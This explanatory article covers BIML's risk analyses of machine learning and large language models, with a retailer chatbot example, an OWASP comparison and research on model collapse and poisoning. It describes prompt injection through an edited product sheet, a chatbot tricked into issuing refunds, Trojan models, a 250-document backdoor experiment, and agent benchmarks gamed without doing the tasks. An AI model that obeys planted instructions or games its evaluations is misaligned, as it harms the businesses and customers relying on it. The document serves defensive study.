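# The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's 2024 risk analysis of large language models

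## 2019 to 2023: from software security to a risk analysis of machine learning

"An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models" is a technical report on the security of the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Berryville, Virginia, published it on 24 January 2024. According to BIML, the report identifies 81 risks and singles out ten as the most important. BIML places 23 of the 81 inside the foundation model, the large general-purpose model that a company such as OpenAI or Google trains and on which others build their products. That figure drew press attention. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported on the day of publication that a lack of visibility into the foundation model lay behind more than a quarter of the risks.

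Gary McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett wrote the report. Their backgrounds appear in BIML's press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, published in Journal of Cyber Policy. McGraw had been chief technology officer of Cigital, a software security consultancy. Figueroa had directed a machine intelligence laboratory at an intelligence contractor, McMahon had been a vice-president at the music recognition company Shazam, and Bonett was an engineer at Verisign, an internet infrastructure company.

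McGraw is known for his work in software security, but he started out in artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and his first publication, in 1989, described a recurrent neural network. He told Rik Farrow, in an interview for the computing association USENIX, that after retiring he began reading machine learning papers to find out what had changed in thirty years. He concluded that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security. BIML began in January 2019.

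### Building a large language model

A large language model takes in text and continues it. McGraw told Farrow that a company builds one in three stages. First, the company collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains a neural network to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The second stage is fine-tuning, in which people specify the output they want for a given input and further training adjusts the network to match. In the third stage, the company writes prompts, which are instructions that steer the finished model in conversation without making deep changes to the network.

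The 2024 report calls the result an "auto-associative predictive generator". According to Farrow, "auto-associative" means that the model learns without supervision, and "predictive generator" means that it predicts the most likely next token. The model adds that token to the text and predicts again.

McGraw goes further and says that such a system cannot understand, reason or think. The mechanism alone does not establish that. A training objective determines what the network gets better at predicting, but not what it must learn in order to predict well, and McGraw grants in the same interview that nobody knows how these networks work. The definition is more useful as a guide to where the risks come from, because if a system's behavior derives from a mass of text that no one has read, that text is a security problem.

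When Farrow suggested training a model on Virginia state law, McGraw answered that every case ever written down would make only a "data puddle", far too little to work with. He also estimated that one large model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, almost all of it for running computers. Researchers therefore cannot easily train two models on different data to see what difference the data make.

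### Flaws, bugs and "penetrate and patch"

The method BIML applied to these systems, architectural risk analysis, is older than the institute. Analysts review a system's design component by component to find what could go wrong before anyone attacks it. In *Architectural Risk Analysis*, a chapter of his textbook *Software Security*, McGraw (2006) divides software security defects into bugs and flaws. Bugs are coding mistakes, many of which automated scanners can find, while flaws are design mistakes that can exist even in code that does exactly what its designers intended.

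One of the chapter's examples is a Diebold electronic voting machine that Avi Rubin and his students at Johns Hopkins University had examined. A voter inserted a smart card, and after the vote the terminal canceled the card by rewriting a value stored on it. Anyone who programmed a card to ignore that command could vote repeatedly. Checking the code for errors would not have fixed this, because the design stored the record of a card's use on the card itself, which the voter controlled. McGraw estimates that design flaws cause about half of all security problems, but the chapter cites no count to support the figure.

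The 2006 procedure begins with a one-page box-and-arrow diagram of the whole system. The analysts check the diagram against a list of known attacks, which works well for familiar problems but poorly for new ones. They also examine the outside software on which the system depends. In a more inventive step, called "ambiguity analysis", at least two analysts separately work out how the system functions, then compare their accounts and investigate any disagreements. McGraw traces this technique to a 1998 review for Visa of Java Card, a smart card system. None of the standard attacks seemed to apply, and the team made progress only when its members tried to explain to one another how the system worked. Finally, the analysts rank the risks by probability and impact.

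McGraw wanted to avoid the habit that security engineers call "penetrate and patch". In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) recall that in the 1990s hackers kept exposing security holes and the press covered each one, but hardly anyone dealt with the engineering that produced them. They saw the same cycle starting in machine learning, with one spectacular attack after another and little work on design.

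In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights* column in 2020, McGraw gave a second reason for starting with architecture. He thought the data used to train, test and operate a machine learning system account for 60% or more of its security risk. That figure is also a judgment, not a measurement. But if it is even roughly right, reviewing the source code, the usual first step in software security, would miss most of the risk.

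### The January 2020 analysis

In August 2019, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues first set out BIML's plan in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*. They sorted the known attacks into six categories, according to whether the attacker manipulates a system's behavior or extracts secrets from it, and whether the target is the input, the training data or the model. They promised a full risk analysis, which came out on 20 January 2020.

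The 2020 analysis keeps the six categories but separates attacks from risks, defining an attack as a coordinated exploit of several risks. Some risks need an attacker, such as someone who plants harmful training data, while others are intrinsic design flaws that engineers introduce by mistake and that can do damage without an attack. In the lecture slides *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw (2023) objects to the common name "adversarial machine learning" because it implies that there must be an attacker.

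McGraw and colleagues drew a generic machine learning system with nine components instead of examining a particular product, reasoning that risks to the generic system would almost certainly apply to a specific one. Some components are processes, and the rest are things or collections of things. To show that the drawing fits a real product, they mapped it onto Google's neural translation system. The table shows their mapping and the number of risks in each component, as McGraw counts them in the slides.

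| Component | Kind | In Google's translation system | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Thing | Google's internal collections, including Wikipedia and news sites | 13 |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Process | Pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into smaller pieces | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | Thing | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | Process | Two recurrent networks, one to encode and one to decode, with an attention module | 11 |
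| 5. Evaluation | Process | Training and refinement until scores on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, are consistent | 7 |
| 6. Inputs | Thing | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| 7. Model | Thing | Millions of learned parameters, plus settings | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | Process | The service that users know as Google Translate | 5 |
| 9. Outputs | Thing | Sentences in the target language | 7 |
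| The system as a whole | – | – | 10 |

Of the 78 risks in total, 28 belong to the first three components, so they arise before any learning takes place. This fits McGraw's view that data matter most. The ten system-wide risks appear only between components or across them. One is overconfidence, where people who rely on a product containing the model treat the model's output as more certain than it is.

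Each risk has a label of the form [component:number:descriptor], which lets the authors refer to it elsewhere in the document. For example, [raw:8:looping] is the eighth risk to raw data. Two risks to the inference algorithm, one about its settings and one about confidence scores, are both mistakenly numbered 3, so the document describes 79 risks under 78 numbers.

An engineer who has made a mapping like Google's is then supposed to go through the list of risks for each component. For the raw data of a translation system, [raw:2:trustworthiness] covers the possibility that someone could tamper with the sources. Under dataset assembly, [assembly:1:encoding integrity] includes the risk that converting text to a simpler character set will strip the accents from Spanish. Looping is the risk that a model's output returns to it as input. The institute reports a rumor that this happened to Google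 Translate in its early days, when pages the system had translated became part of its training material. On the next page, in the list of remedies, the institute presents the same story as fact, and it cites no source in either place. Its remedy is to look for loops in data streams and avoid them.

However, McGraw and colleagues only map Google's system to the nine boxes and leave the risk-by-risk review to the reader. The example shows that the boxes fit a real product, but not what an analysis of that product would find.

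The 2006 textbook ranks risks by probability and impact, but the 2020 analysis gives neither for any of its entries. It could hardly do so, since a generic system has no owner whose losses anyone could estimate. Its rankings therefore rest on the authors' judgment, including its list of the ten most serious risks. That list begins with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that trick a model into error. McGraw told a reporter, in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, that the work was more about identifying risks than about what to do with them, and that identifying them was "more than half the battle".

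### Shostack's review

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, reviewed the analysis in 2020 in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Many in the field use "threat modeling" to mean much the same thing as this kind of risk analysis. Shostack considered the analysis an important step toward a systematic security analysis of machine learning. He noted with interest that it tied each threat to an element of the design, and he thought the system-wide risks complemented the component lists well. He also called the 78 risks the BIML-78, a name that BIML later adopted.

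He found the analysis hard to use. Some entries overlapped, and he could not tell which problems belonged under data confidentiality and which under data storage. Others mixed different kinds of things, such as an attacker's action, a malfunction and the legal consequences of a failure. Some names puzzled him, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data. He found no controls for the system as a whole, and no explanation of when a team should use the long list or how to work through it. He contrasted it with STRIDE, Microsoft's mnemonic for six types of attack, which a team can apply in a single session. He concluded that BIML had produced "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though its core could become part of one.

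The list is mixed partly because BIML includes honest engineering mistakes as well as attacks. The complaint about repetition is harder to answer. Looping alone appears three times, as [raw:8:looping], [input:4:looped input] and [output:7:looped output], and the last entry does little more than refer back to the second. Shostack misread the structure in two places. He first thought that the top ten had no explicit link to the 78 risks, which he corrected in an update, and he treated the ten system-wide risks as a separate list, although McGraw's slides count them among the 78. But he fairly remarked that BIML could test how well the document served its intended readers, and he guessed that people already working on machine learning security would get the most from it.

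### Looping and language models, 2023

ChatGPT greatly expanded the scope of the looping risk. In 2023, after a panel on language models at a conference in Washington, McGraw wrote a column, also available as CISO2CISO's *Expert Insight*. He quoted the 2020 entry on looping in full and applied it to the web. Companies train language models on text scraped from the internet, and people publish the models' output there. McGraw asked readers to imagine the point at which models of doubtful quality had written most of the text that was easy to scrape, so that new models would learn from the errors of old ones. The 2020 loop ran through one company's translation service, but this one could run through the whole industry's shared source of training data, where no single engineer could follow the earlier advice to find the loop and avoid it.

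The column offers no measurements. McGraw was enthusiastic about the technology, writing that he had not had so much fun with a new one since the 1990s, and he dismissed a proposed moratorium on research as silly. Several of his other warnings have counterparts in the BIML-78, including bias learned from old data and confidential information leaking from a trained model. His warnings about deepfakes and lost jobs have no counterparts there because they concern what people do with a system that works.

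McGraw's slides of July 2023 still ranked adversarial examples first among the top five risks. Looping was not on that list, nor had it been in the top ten of 2020. Six months later, BIML ranked looping first, under the name "recursive pollution".

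## January 2024: the 81 risks, component by component

For the 2024 report, BIML kept its nine-component diagram and worked through it again with large language models in mind. It wanted to show that engineers can adapt the BIML-78 to a particular kind of system, and to give a detailed account of the risks in this one. In Decipher's *Q&A*, an edited podcast transcript, McGraw recalled that when BIML adjusted the diagram, four of the nine components turned out to be inside a black box. BIML uses that term for the parts of a foundation model's construction that the vendor decides on and does not disclose. McGraw did not name the four, but he mentioned decisions about which training data to use, how to divide them and how to tell when training is finished. Three of the four are therefore probably dataset assembly, datasets and evaluation, and the fourth is most likely the learning algorithm.

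### How the 81 risks add up

jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), a blog post that takes the report's title, reproduces the abstract. BIML sorts the risks by component and also includes black-box risks and risks of the system as a whole. The top ten are a subset of the 81. So are the 23 black-box risks, since McGraw told Dark Reading that the researchers had classified 23 of the 81 as black-box issues. It is less clear whether each of the 23 also has a place under a component. The abstract mentions them as a group of their own, while "classified" suggests a tag on risks that the authors had already placed elsewhere. Nor does the rise from 78 to 81 mean that BIML found only three new risks, because the authors could also have dropped or merged old ones.

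The remedies also changed. In 2020 they were for engineers, but McGraw told Farrow that each of the 23 black-box risks now comes with a suggestion for how regulators could manage the risk or at least open the black box. An engineer who rents a finished model could do little with advice on how to build one.

Suppose, for example, that a furniture retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns. It rents a foundation model and uses it unchanged. When a customer asks a question, the retailer's software searches its internal documents for relevant passages, pastes them into the prompt with the question, and sends everything to the vendor's servers. Engineers call this retrieval. The bracketed labels that follow come from the 2020 analysis, in which McGraw and colleagues explain how each risk works.

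### Raw data, dataset assembly and datasets

In 2020, BIML used "raw data" broadly, to include the data a system handles in operation as well as its training material. This component therefore covers the retailer's documents as well as the web text that the vendor scraped. One risk is [raw:1:data confidentiality], which arises because a model trained on confidential data has some of those data built into it, and an attacker can extract them through ordinary queries. BIML's 2020 recommendation was to design the system so that extraction takes a lot of effort. The retailer avoids this problem by not training on its documents, but it has a simpler one. If someone leaves a draft price list in the document store, the chatbot may quote it to a customer who asks about prices.

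Retrieval does help with [raw:4:legal]. A person may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, but removing a record from a training set does not remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it. Retraining the model from scratch would, but this is usually prohibitively expensive. With retrieval, the retailer can delete a document from its own store, and the next search will not find it. This does not remove anything the vendor's model learned about the same person.

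Dataset assembly turns raw material into something a learning algorithm can process, and it is where language models differ most from the systems of 2020. Engineers used to choose the encoding, the form in which a system represents its data, so the 2020 remedy for [raw:6:representation] was to review that choice by hand and check it periodically. McGraw told Farrow that language models do the encoding themselves. The vendor's software cuts text into tokens, and training then gives each token a long series of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts them until they are useful for prediction. Nobody decided what any one number should mean, so a reviewer can't check the encoding by reading it.

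Engineers at the vendor still decide how to cut text into tokens, and McGraw gives tokenization as an example of where encoding can go wrong. The retailer also has its own encoding to manage, because retrieval software commonly converts each passage into an embedding and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. The retailer cannot read these numbers either, but it can ask fifty questions about returns and check whether the search finds the returns policy.

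Filtering carries a different risk, [assembly:6:filter], because an attacker who knows how a company screens its raw data can write harmful material that passes the screen. The general remedy in 2020 was to look for statistical anomalies before admitting data, which would not catch text written to look normal.

For the third component, datasets, the 2020 analysis gives the example of a program that sorts documents by topic after training on a lot of English and very little Spanish. It puts all the Spanish documents in one group, regardless of topic ([data:5:dataset weak rep]). The analysis advises engineers to compare the training data statistically with the test data. The retailer can test its chatbot in Spanish but cannot make this comparison because it does not have the training set. Even McGraw has to estimate the size of such sets. He gave Farrow a figure of 1.4 trillion data points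 for GPT-4 and gave Decipher a figure of fourteen trillion examples for current models, and he complained that OpenAI had stopped publishing such details.

### Learning algorithm and evaluation

The learning algorithm's risks include [alg:9:hyperparameters], which concerns settings that people choose before training, such as how strongly each example changes the network. Someone who secretly altered these settings could damage the model, and the authors thought a hard-to-detect change would be an ideal insider attack. They recommend writing down the reason for each setting and then locking it, though only the vendor can do this for a rented model.

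[alg:1:online] matters less to the retailer. It applies to systems that keep learning while in use, which attackers can gradually push in the wrong direction. The retailer's model does not learn from conversations as they happen, but the risk returns in a slower form if the vendor trains the next model on them.

Of the remedies that the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) proposed in 2020, the one for evaluation has aged worst. According to [eval:2:bad eval data], a test misleads when its questions differ too much from what the system will meet in use, or resemble the training data too closely. BIML proposed public test sets with known error rates. But companies that train language models scrape the web, where public test sets are posted, often with the answers, so a model can score well because it has already seen the test. In its 2026 newsletter *No Security Meter for AI*, which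 announces a paper of the same name, BIML itself complains that publication often contaminates benchmarks. The retailer would learn more from a few hundred real customer questions that it has never published, with answers written by its own staff.

### Inputs and the model

In 2020 the typical malicious input was an adversarial example, such as an altered image. A language model accepts any text. McGraw compares it to an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, except that this one is "unstructured" and "unpredictable". An ordinary API rejects any request that isn't in a fixed format. Free text has no fixed format, so the retailer's software cannot use format to reject a dangerous message.

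Another difficulty is that the retailer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as a single stretch of text. If a supplier who can edit product sheets adds a sentence telling the chatbot to promise everyone a full refund, the model may follow it, since nothing reliably separates an instruction from a passage that merely contains one. *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the use of natural language as a single medium as a core security challenge. McGraw and colleagues came close to the problem in 2020 with [system:9:API encoding], a warning about mixing data with commands, but engineers know how to keep the two apart in conventional software.

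BIML's 2020 remedies for input risks transfer poorly to language models. For [input:2:controlled input stream], where an attacker manipulates what the system receives, BIML suggests using several different kinds of sensors so that nobody can fool them all, but a customer's typed question has no second sensor to check it against. For [input:3:dirty input], it suggests filters, but warns that attackers can target those too. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, took a similar view of language model guardrails, telling Dark Reading that malicious prompts can eventually get past any set of rules.

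The model itself is the seventh component. Under [model:2:Trojan], the risk is that a model built by someone else contains hidden behavior that its builder or an intruder can later trigger. Under [model:1:improper re-use], a sound model fails because people apply it to a task it wasn't designed for. BIML asks those who release models to describe precisely what their systems do and how they control the risks, so this remedy already depended on the supplier in 2020. McGraw told TechTarget that users can do little to manage architectural flaws in a foundation model. The retailer can switch vendors, but by BIML's account it would find no useful metrics for comparing models.

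### Inference and outputs

Inference means running the finished model. McGraw told Decipher that the same machine in the same state will sometimes give different answers to the same words. This happens mainly because of sampling, in which the program calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one partly at random. McGraw attributed the variation to the slipperiness of natural language, which is an incomplete explanation. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token. The 2020 analysis lists sampling temperature under [inference:3:hyperparameters] as something an attacker might change after testing is over. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, though they can still be wrong.

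Because the chatbot samples its replies, a small number of tests can easily miss an error. Suppose it misstates the returns policy in one out of a hundred replies to a certain question, and the replies are independent. Ten trials will miss the error about 90% of the time. The retailer would need to ask the same question about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Rewording the question slightly may change the error rate.

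Another inference risk, [inference:5:user risk], is that people who use a remote system expose their interests, and possibly their input, to its owner. For the retailer, that input includes customers' questions and every internal passage its software retrieves.

Outputs are the only component for which the 2020 analysis offers no remedies. The output risks include an attacker who alters the output on its way to the user ([output:1:direct]) and decisions that arrive without an explanation, so errors go unnoticed ([output:5:transparency]). A classifier's output is easier to check than a paragraph about refunds, because it can be compared with a list of permitted categories. In Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*, James Wickett, who runs DryRun Security, advises developers to treat the model as "untrusted compute" rather than as the brain of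 the application. For the retailer, that could mean showing the customer the policy passage next to the answer and having an employee approve each refund.

The table sets out the retailer's position for each component.

| Component | What the retailer can inspect | What it can change | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data | Its own documents | Which documents it keeps, and who may edit them | What the vendor scraped |
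| 2. Dataset assembly | How its software divides documents into passages | Passage length and filtering | The vendor's cleaning and tokenization |
| 3. Datasets | Its document store and test questions | Both of these | The contents of the training set |
| 4. Learning algorithm | Whatever the vendor publishes | Nothing | The training method and settings |
| 5. Evaluation | Published scores and its own results | Its own tests | How the vendor judged the model ready |
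| 6. Inputs | Questions, retrieved passages and its own instructions | Instructions, filters and search rules | Any text the vendor adds |
| 7. Model | Only its behavior | Which model it rents | The absence of hidden behavior |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The settings open to customers | Those settings, often including temperature | Server security and the handling of messages |
| 9. Outputs | Every answer | Checks before an answer reaches the customer | Any filtering by the vendor |

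The retailer has the most control at the two ends of the system, over its own documents and the model's inputs and outputs. It can do little about the parts in between except test them.

### Comparison with OWASP's list

Developers who build on language models are more likely to start from a shorter list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. According to CrowdStrike, the list focuses on how a model interacts with inputs, context, tools, plugins and data sources. The next table matches the 2025 edition to the closest entries in the BIML-78.

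| OWASP 2025 | Closest entries in BIML's 2020 list | What those entries leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | [input:2:controlled input stream], [system:9:API encoding] | Instructions hidden in ordinary text |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | [raw:1:data confidentiality], [model:4:training set reveal] | Leaks of text from the prompt |
| 3. Supply chain | [data:2:transfer], [model:2:Trojan] | Plugins |
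| 4. Data and model poisoning | [data:1:poisoning], [model:2:Trojan] | Little |
| 5. Improper output handling | [system:5:error propagation] | Output that another program runs as code |
| 6. Excessive agency | None | Models with the power to act |
| 7. System prompt leakage | None | Secrets in the developer's instructions |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | [raw:2:trustworthiness], [raw:3:storage] | Attacks on the embeddings themselves |
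| 9. Misinformation | [system:2:overconfidence] | Fluent invention of facts |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | [system:10:denial of service], [model:5:steal the box] | The bill for excessive use |

Eight of the ten have at least a partial counterpart, which is a good result for a list that predates ChatGPT by almost three years. In 2024 BIML filled the first gap by putting prompt manipulation in its top ten. OWASP added system prompt leakage and embedding weaknesses only after BIML's report came out, but excessive agency was already in OWASP's 2023 edition.

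Agents are the more serious omission. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output can send an email or pay out money. The abstract of the 2024 report mentions people who use "a chain of LLMs", but neither the abstract nor McGraw's interviews with Farrow and Decipher discuss tools or retrieval stores. As the chatbot example shows, retrieval fits the nine components fairly well, because a document store is raw data and a retrieved passage is input. An agent's actions fit less well. The 2020 analysis recommends least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires, but applies it mainly to people and systems that might access the data and the model. Engineers must also limit what an agent can access.

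If the retailer let its chatbot issue refunds, a customer with no authority over the company's money could try to talk the chatbot into paying. A chatbot that complied would be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. BIML has since discussed agents and confused deputies in episode 157 of its Silver Bullet Security Podcast. OWASP has issued a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which according to NHIMG covers unsafe tool use as well as excessive agency. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* also has separate parts on agents and on retrieval.

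BIML covers badly designed evaluations and poorly chosen training settings, which an application developer inherits and cannot fix. None of OWASP's ten entries covers these problems. The two lists can be used together, as in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, which pairs each recommended control with the OWASP and BIML threats it mitigates. For encrypting data in transit, it lists the BIML threats of input extraction and training data extraction. Both are among BIML's six attack categories, which are easier to cross-reference than a list of several dozen risks.

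### Risks without likelihoods

In his interviews with Farrow and Decipher, McGraw attaches no probability or cost to any of the 81 risks. The 2020 analysis ranks its risks within each component, also without figures. It advises engineers to deal with the most serious risks first and to stop once the risk in every component is acceptable, but they cannot do either from the list alone.

The 23 black-box risks make up 28% of the 81, but not necessarily 28% of the danger. The number of entries depends on how finely the institute divided each subject, and one entry may matter more than ten others.

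On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack compared the BIML-78 to a library rather than a checklist or a prompt. The comparison fits its successor fairly well, since an engineer can go through the entries, strike out those that do not apply and find out who is responsible for the rest. The retailer would have to supply its own figures for likelihood and impact. It knows how many people can edit its returns policy and what a wrongly promised refund costs, while the theft of the model would mainly be the vendor's loss. The OWASP AI Exchange, a longer guide, makes estimating likelihood and impact its second step, after identifying the risks.

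BIML doubts that anyone can measure the security of a whole AI system. Its 2026 newsletter cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that someone could manipulate eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. McGraw (2026) adds in *No Security Meter for AI*, the abstract of a talk at Purdue University, that security is an emergent property of a system, which makes it even harder to capture in a benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, quotes BIML's advice to clean up training data and rely on good assurance processes. Fortune (2026) reported in April that even the meaning of measuring an AI system's security was unsettled.

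BIML's argument is strongest against giving a whole system a single score. The retailer can still measure one failure in one product by repeating a question about returns, but it has to run the test again when the vendor updates the model.

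## The ten risks ranked highest, and the evidence on them since 2024

McGraw told Farrow in an interview that data debt came second in the 2024 ranking, after recursive pollution. BIML also calls these two the biggest risks in its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. The interview covers five more of the ten risks without ranking them.

| 2024 risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Recursive pollution | Wrong output from models enters later training data, and new models learn it |
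| 2. Data debt | Companies train on data sets too large to check or clean, and the cost stays with the model |
| Improper use | People give a language model a task for which it is unsuited |
| Prompt manipulation | A user words the input so that the model does what its builder did not intend |
| Poison in the data | The training data contain harmful material, which an attacker may have planted |
| Data ownership | The training data belong to someone else, who may object or be able to recover them from the model |
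| Encoding integrity | The conversion of data into a form the model can process distorts what it learns |

The complete 2020 list comes from McGraw and colleagues. The last column matches it to the seven risks above.

| 2020 risk | Meaning | Closest 2024 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial examples | Small changes to an input make the model err | Prompt manipulation |
| 2. Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the training data | Poison in the data |
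| 3. Online system manipulation | An attacker gradually misleads a system that learns while in use | – |
| 4. Transfer learning attack | A compromised or unsuitable base model passes its faults on | Improper use, in part |
| 5. Data confidentiality | An attacker extracts secrets that training built into the model | Data ownership, in part |
| 6. Data trustworthiness | Data sources are unreliable or open to tampering | Data debt |
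| 7. Reproducibility | Nobody can repeat poorly reported results | – |
| 8. Overfitting | The model memorizes its training data and fails on new data | – |
| 9. Encoding integrity | Processing before training biases the model | Encoding integrity |
| 10. Output integrity | An attacker alters the output on its way to the user | – |

BIML's top two risks for 2024 can arise without an attacker, unlike its top five for 2020, which all involve one. Even in 2020, BIML suspected that adversarial examples got more attention than they deserved. Its rankings lack measurements, but since 2024 other researchers have supplied them, mostly for recursive pollution and poisoning.

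### How recursive pollution works

Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* quotes the 2024 report's warning that "ML systems should not eat their own output." McGraw has explained the harm in two ways. In one, a model learns something false, produces something more false, and passes it to the next model. In the other, which he gave in the Decipher podcast, each round of training cuts off the tails of a bell curve, so the rare cases that experts argue about disappear even if nothing was false at first.

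The second account is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare side effect of a drug. A random sample of 500 documents has a 61% chance of missing it. If the next model learns about the drug only from a sample that missed the side effect, it can't pass that information on to later models. A larger sample would probably include this side effect but still miss rarer facts.

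The spread of the data shrinks as well. In a simple example, each round draws n values from a normal distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The next round draws from the new distribution. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean lies at the center of the sample, the fitted variance is on average only 1 − 1/n times the variance of the distribution the sample came from. After k rounds, the expected variance is the original multiplied by (1 − 1/n)^k. With n = 100 and k = 100, about 37% of the original variance is left.

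The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance, less than the average, which a few lucky runs pull up. With a million values per round, however, a hundred rounds would remove about 0.01% of the expected variance. The example proves that a closed loop loses information, but the rate depends on the amount of data and on whether the loop is really closed.

### Model collapse in experiments

The paper McGraw praised to Farrow was by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They described "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a data set of the same size. They trained the next model on that output and repeated the process. When no original text remained in the training data, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text,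 rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

A second version of the experiment kept 10% of the original data in every round, and the damage was much smaller. According to *Data integrity in the age of AI*, keeping some original data slows the decline but does not stop it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to replacing old training data with each new model's output, because the old data stay online when a new model comes out. They instead kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. For linear regression, they derived the result exactly. If each round's data replace the last, the test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching 100 times the first-round error after 100 rounds. If the data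 accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first-round error. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories and in models that generate images and molecular structures.

This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but a weaker one to BIML, because a bound on average error does not remove any particular falsehood. A model can keep its variety and still repeat an invented court case that appeared on a hundred web pages in its training data. "Model collapse" means a loss of quality and variety, while McGraw's "recursive pollution" also covers errors that spread through a model that otherwise seems to work well. There is much less experimental evidence on these errors.

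Laboratories have meanwhile trained models on model output, but selectively. For its R1 model (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier version generate many answers to reasoning problems, kept those that passed its checks, and used about 600,000 of them for further training. Selection changes the feedback loop because the next model trains on the previous one's successful answers rather than on everything it generated.

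Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to test synthetic text more broadly in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When the data budget was large, training on a mix of one part model-rephrased web text to two parts ordinary web text reached the same quality five to ten times faster. Textbook-style material written from scratch by a model did worse, and some of those results fitted the predictions of model collapse. The study covered only one round of training, so it could not show the effects of repeated rounds.

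BIML's rule against training models on their own output is therefore too strong. McGraw told Decipher that the remedy was to train foundation models on data without "wrongness", and that somebody would have to decide what was wrong. A program can often identify errors in mathematics and code, but it usually can't in history or medical advice, where an error that sounds right is likely to get through the filter.

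Data from outside the loop is also getting harder to identify. McGraw considers any scrape of the web after 2021 suspect. Harvard JOLT's *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* treats synthetic text online as a potentially significant problem for anyone training future models. McGraw told Farrow in an interview about the 2024 report that the feedback was already happening, and fast. But models have become far more capable since then, so the feedback has not caused an industry-wide decline. A loss confined to rare knowledge could still go unnoticed, since popular benchmarks mostly test other things.

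### Data debt

A company that trains on unchecked data saves money at first, but faults are harder to remove from a finished model than documents are from a data set. According to Dark Reading, developers evaluate their data only superficially because there is so much of it. McGraw gives a figure of 14 trillion training examples. If those are tokens, they amount to roughly 10 trillion words, which would take one person reading full-time about 350,000 years.

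Software can filter data at that scale, so the debt matters only if the small amount of bad text that slips through does harm. Daniel Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. The researchers planted the misinformation deliberately, but a model would learn the same errors from the same text if the people who wrote it had believed it.

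### Poisoning with 250 documents

In 2020 BIML advised engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, suggests that this is the wrong quantity to look at. Alexandra Souly wrote the paper with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

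The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger. In this case, the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

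A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. The 250 documents made up only about one in 600,000 of its training tokens.

Reports often overstate the result. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) applies it to models "of any size", and the summary of Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, says that fewer than 300 files can mislead a language model. But the largest model in the experiment was small by the standards of 2025 commercial products, and gibberish is easy to teach and does little damage. Polygraf AI's *AI Supply Chain Security* adds that attackers still have to get their documents into a particular company's training set. It is also unclear how well such a backdoor would survive a commercial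 model's later stages of training.

Getting poisoned documents into the training data may not be very hard. Patrick Fussell of IBM told CSO Online that an attacker who knows when a company scrapes Wikipedia only has to plant the material in that window. The experiment showed that enlarging the data set does not make a fixed amount of poison harmless, at least for simple backdoors and the sizes tested.

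### Whether pollution is worse than poison

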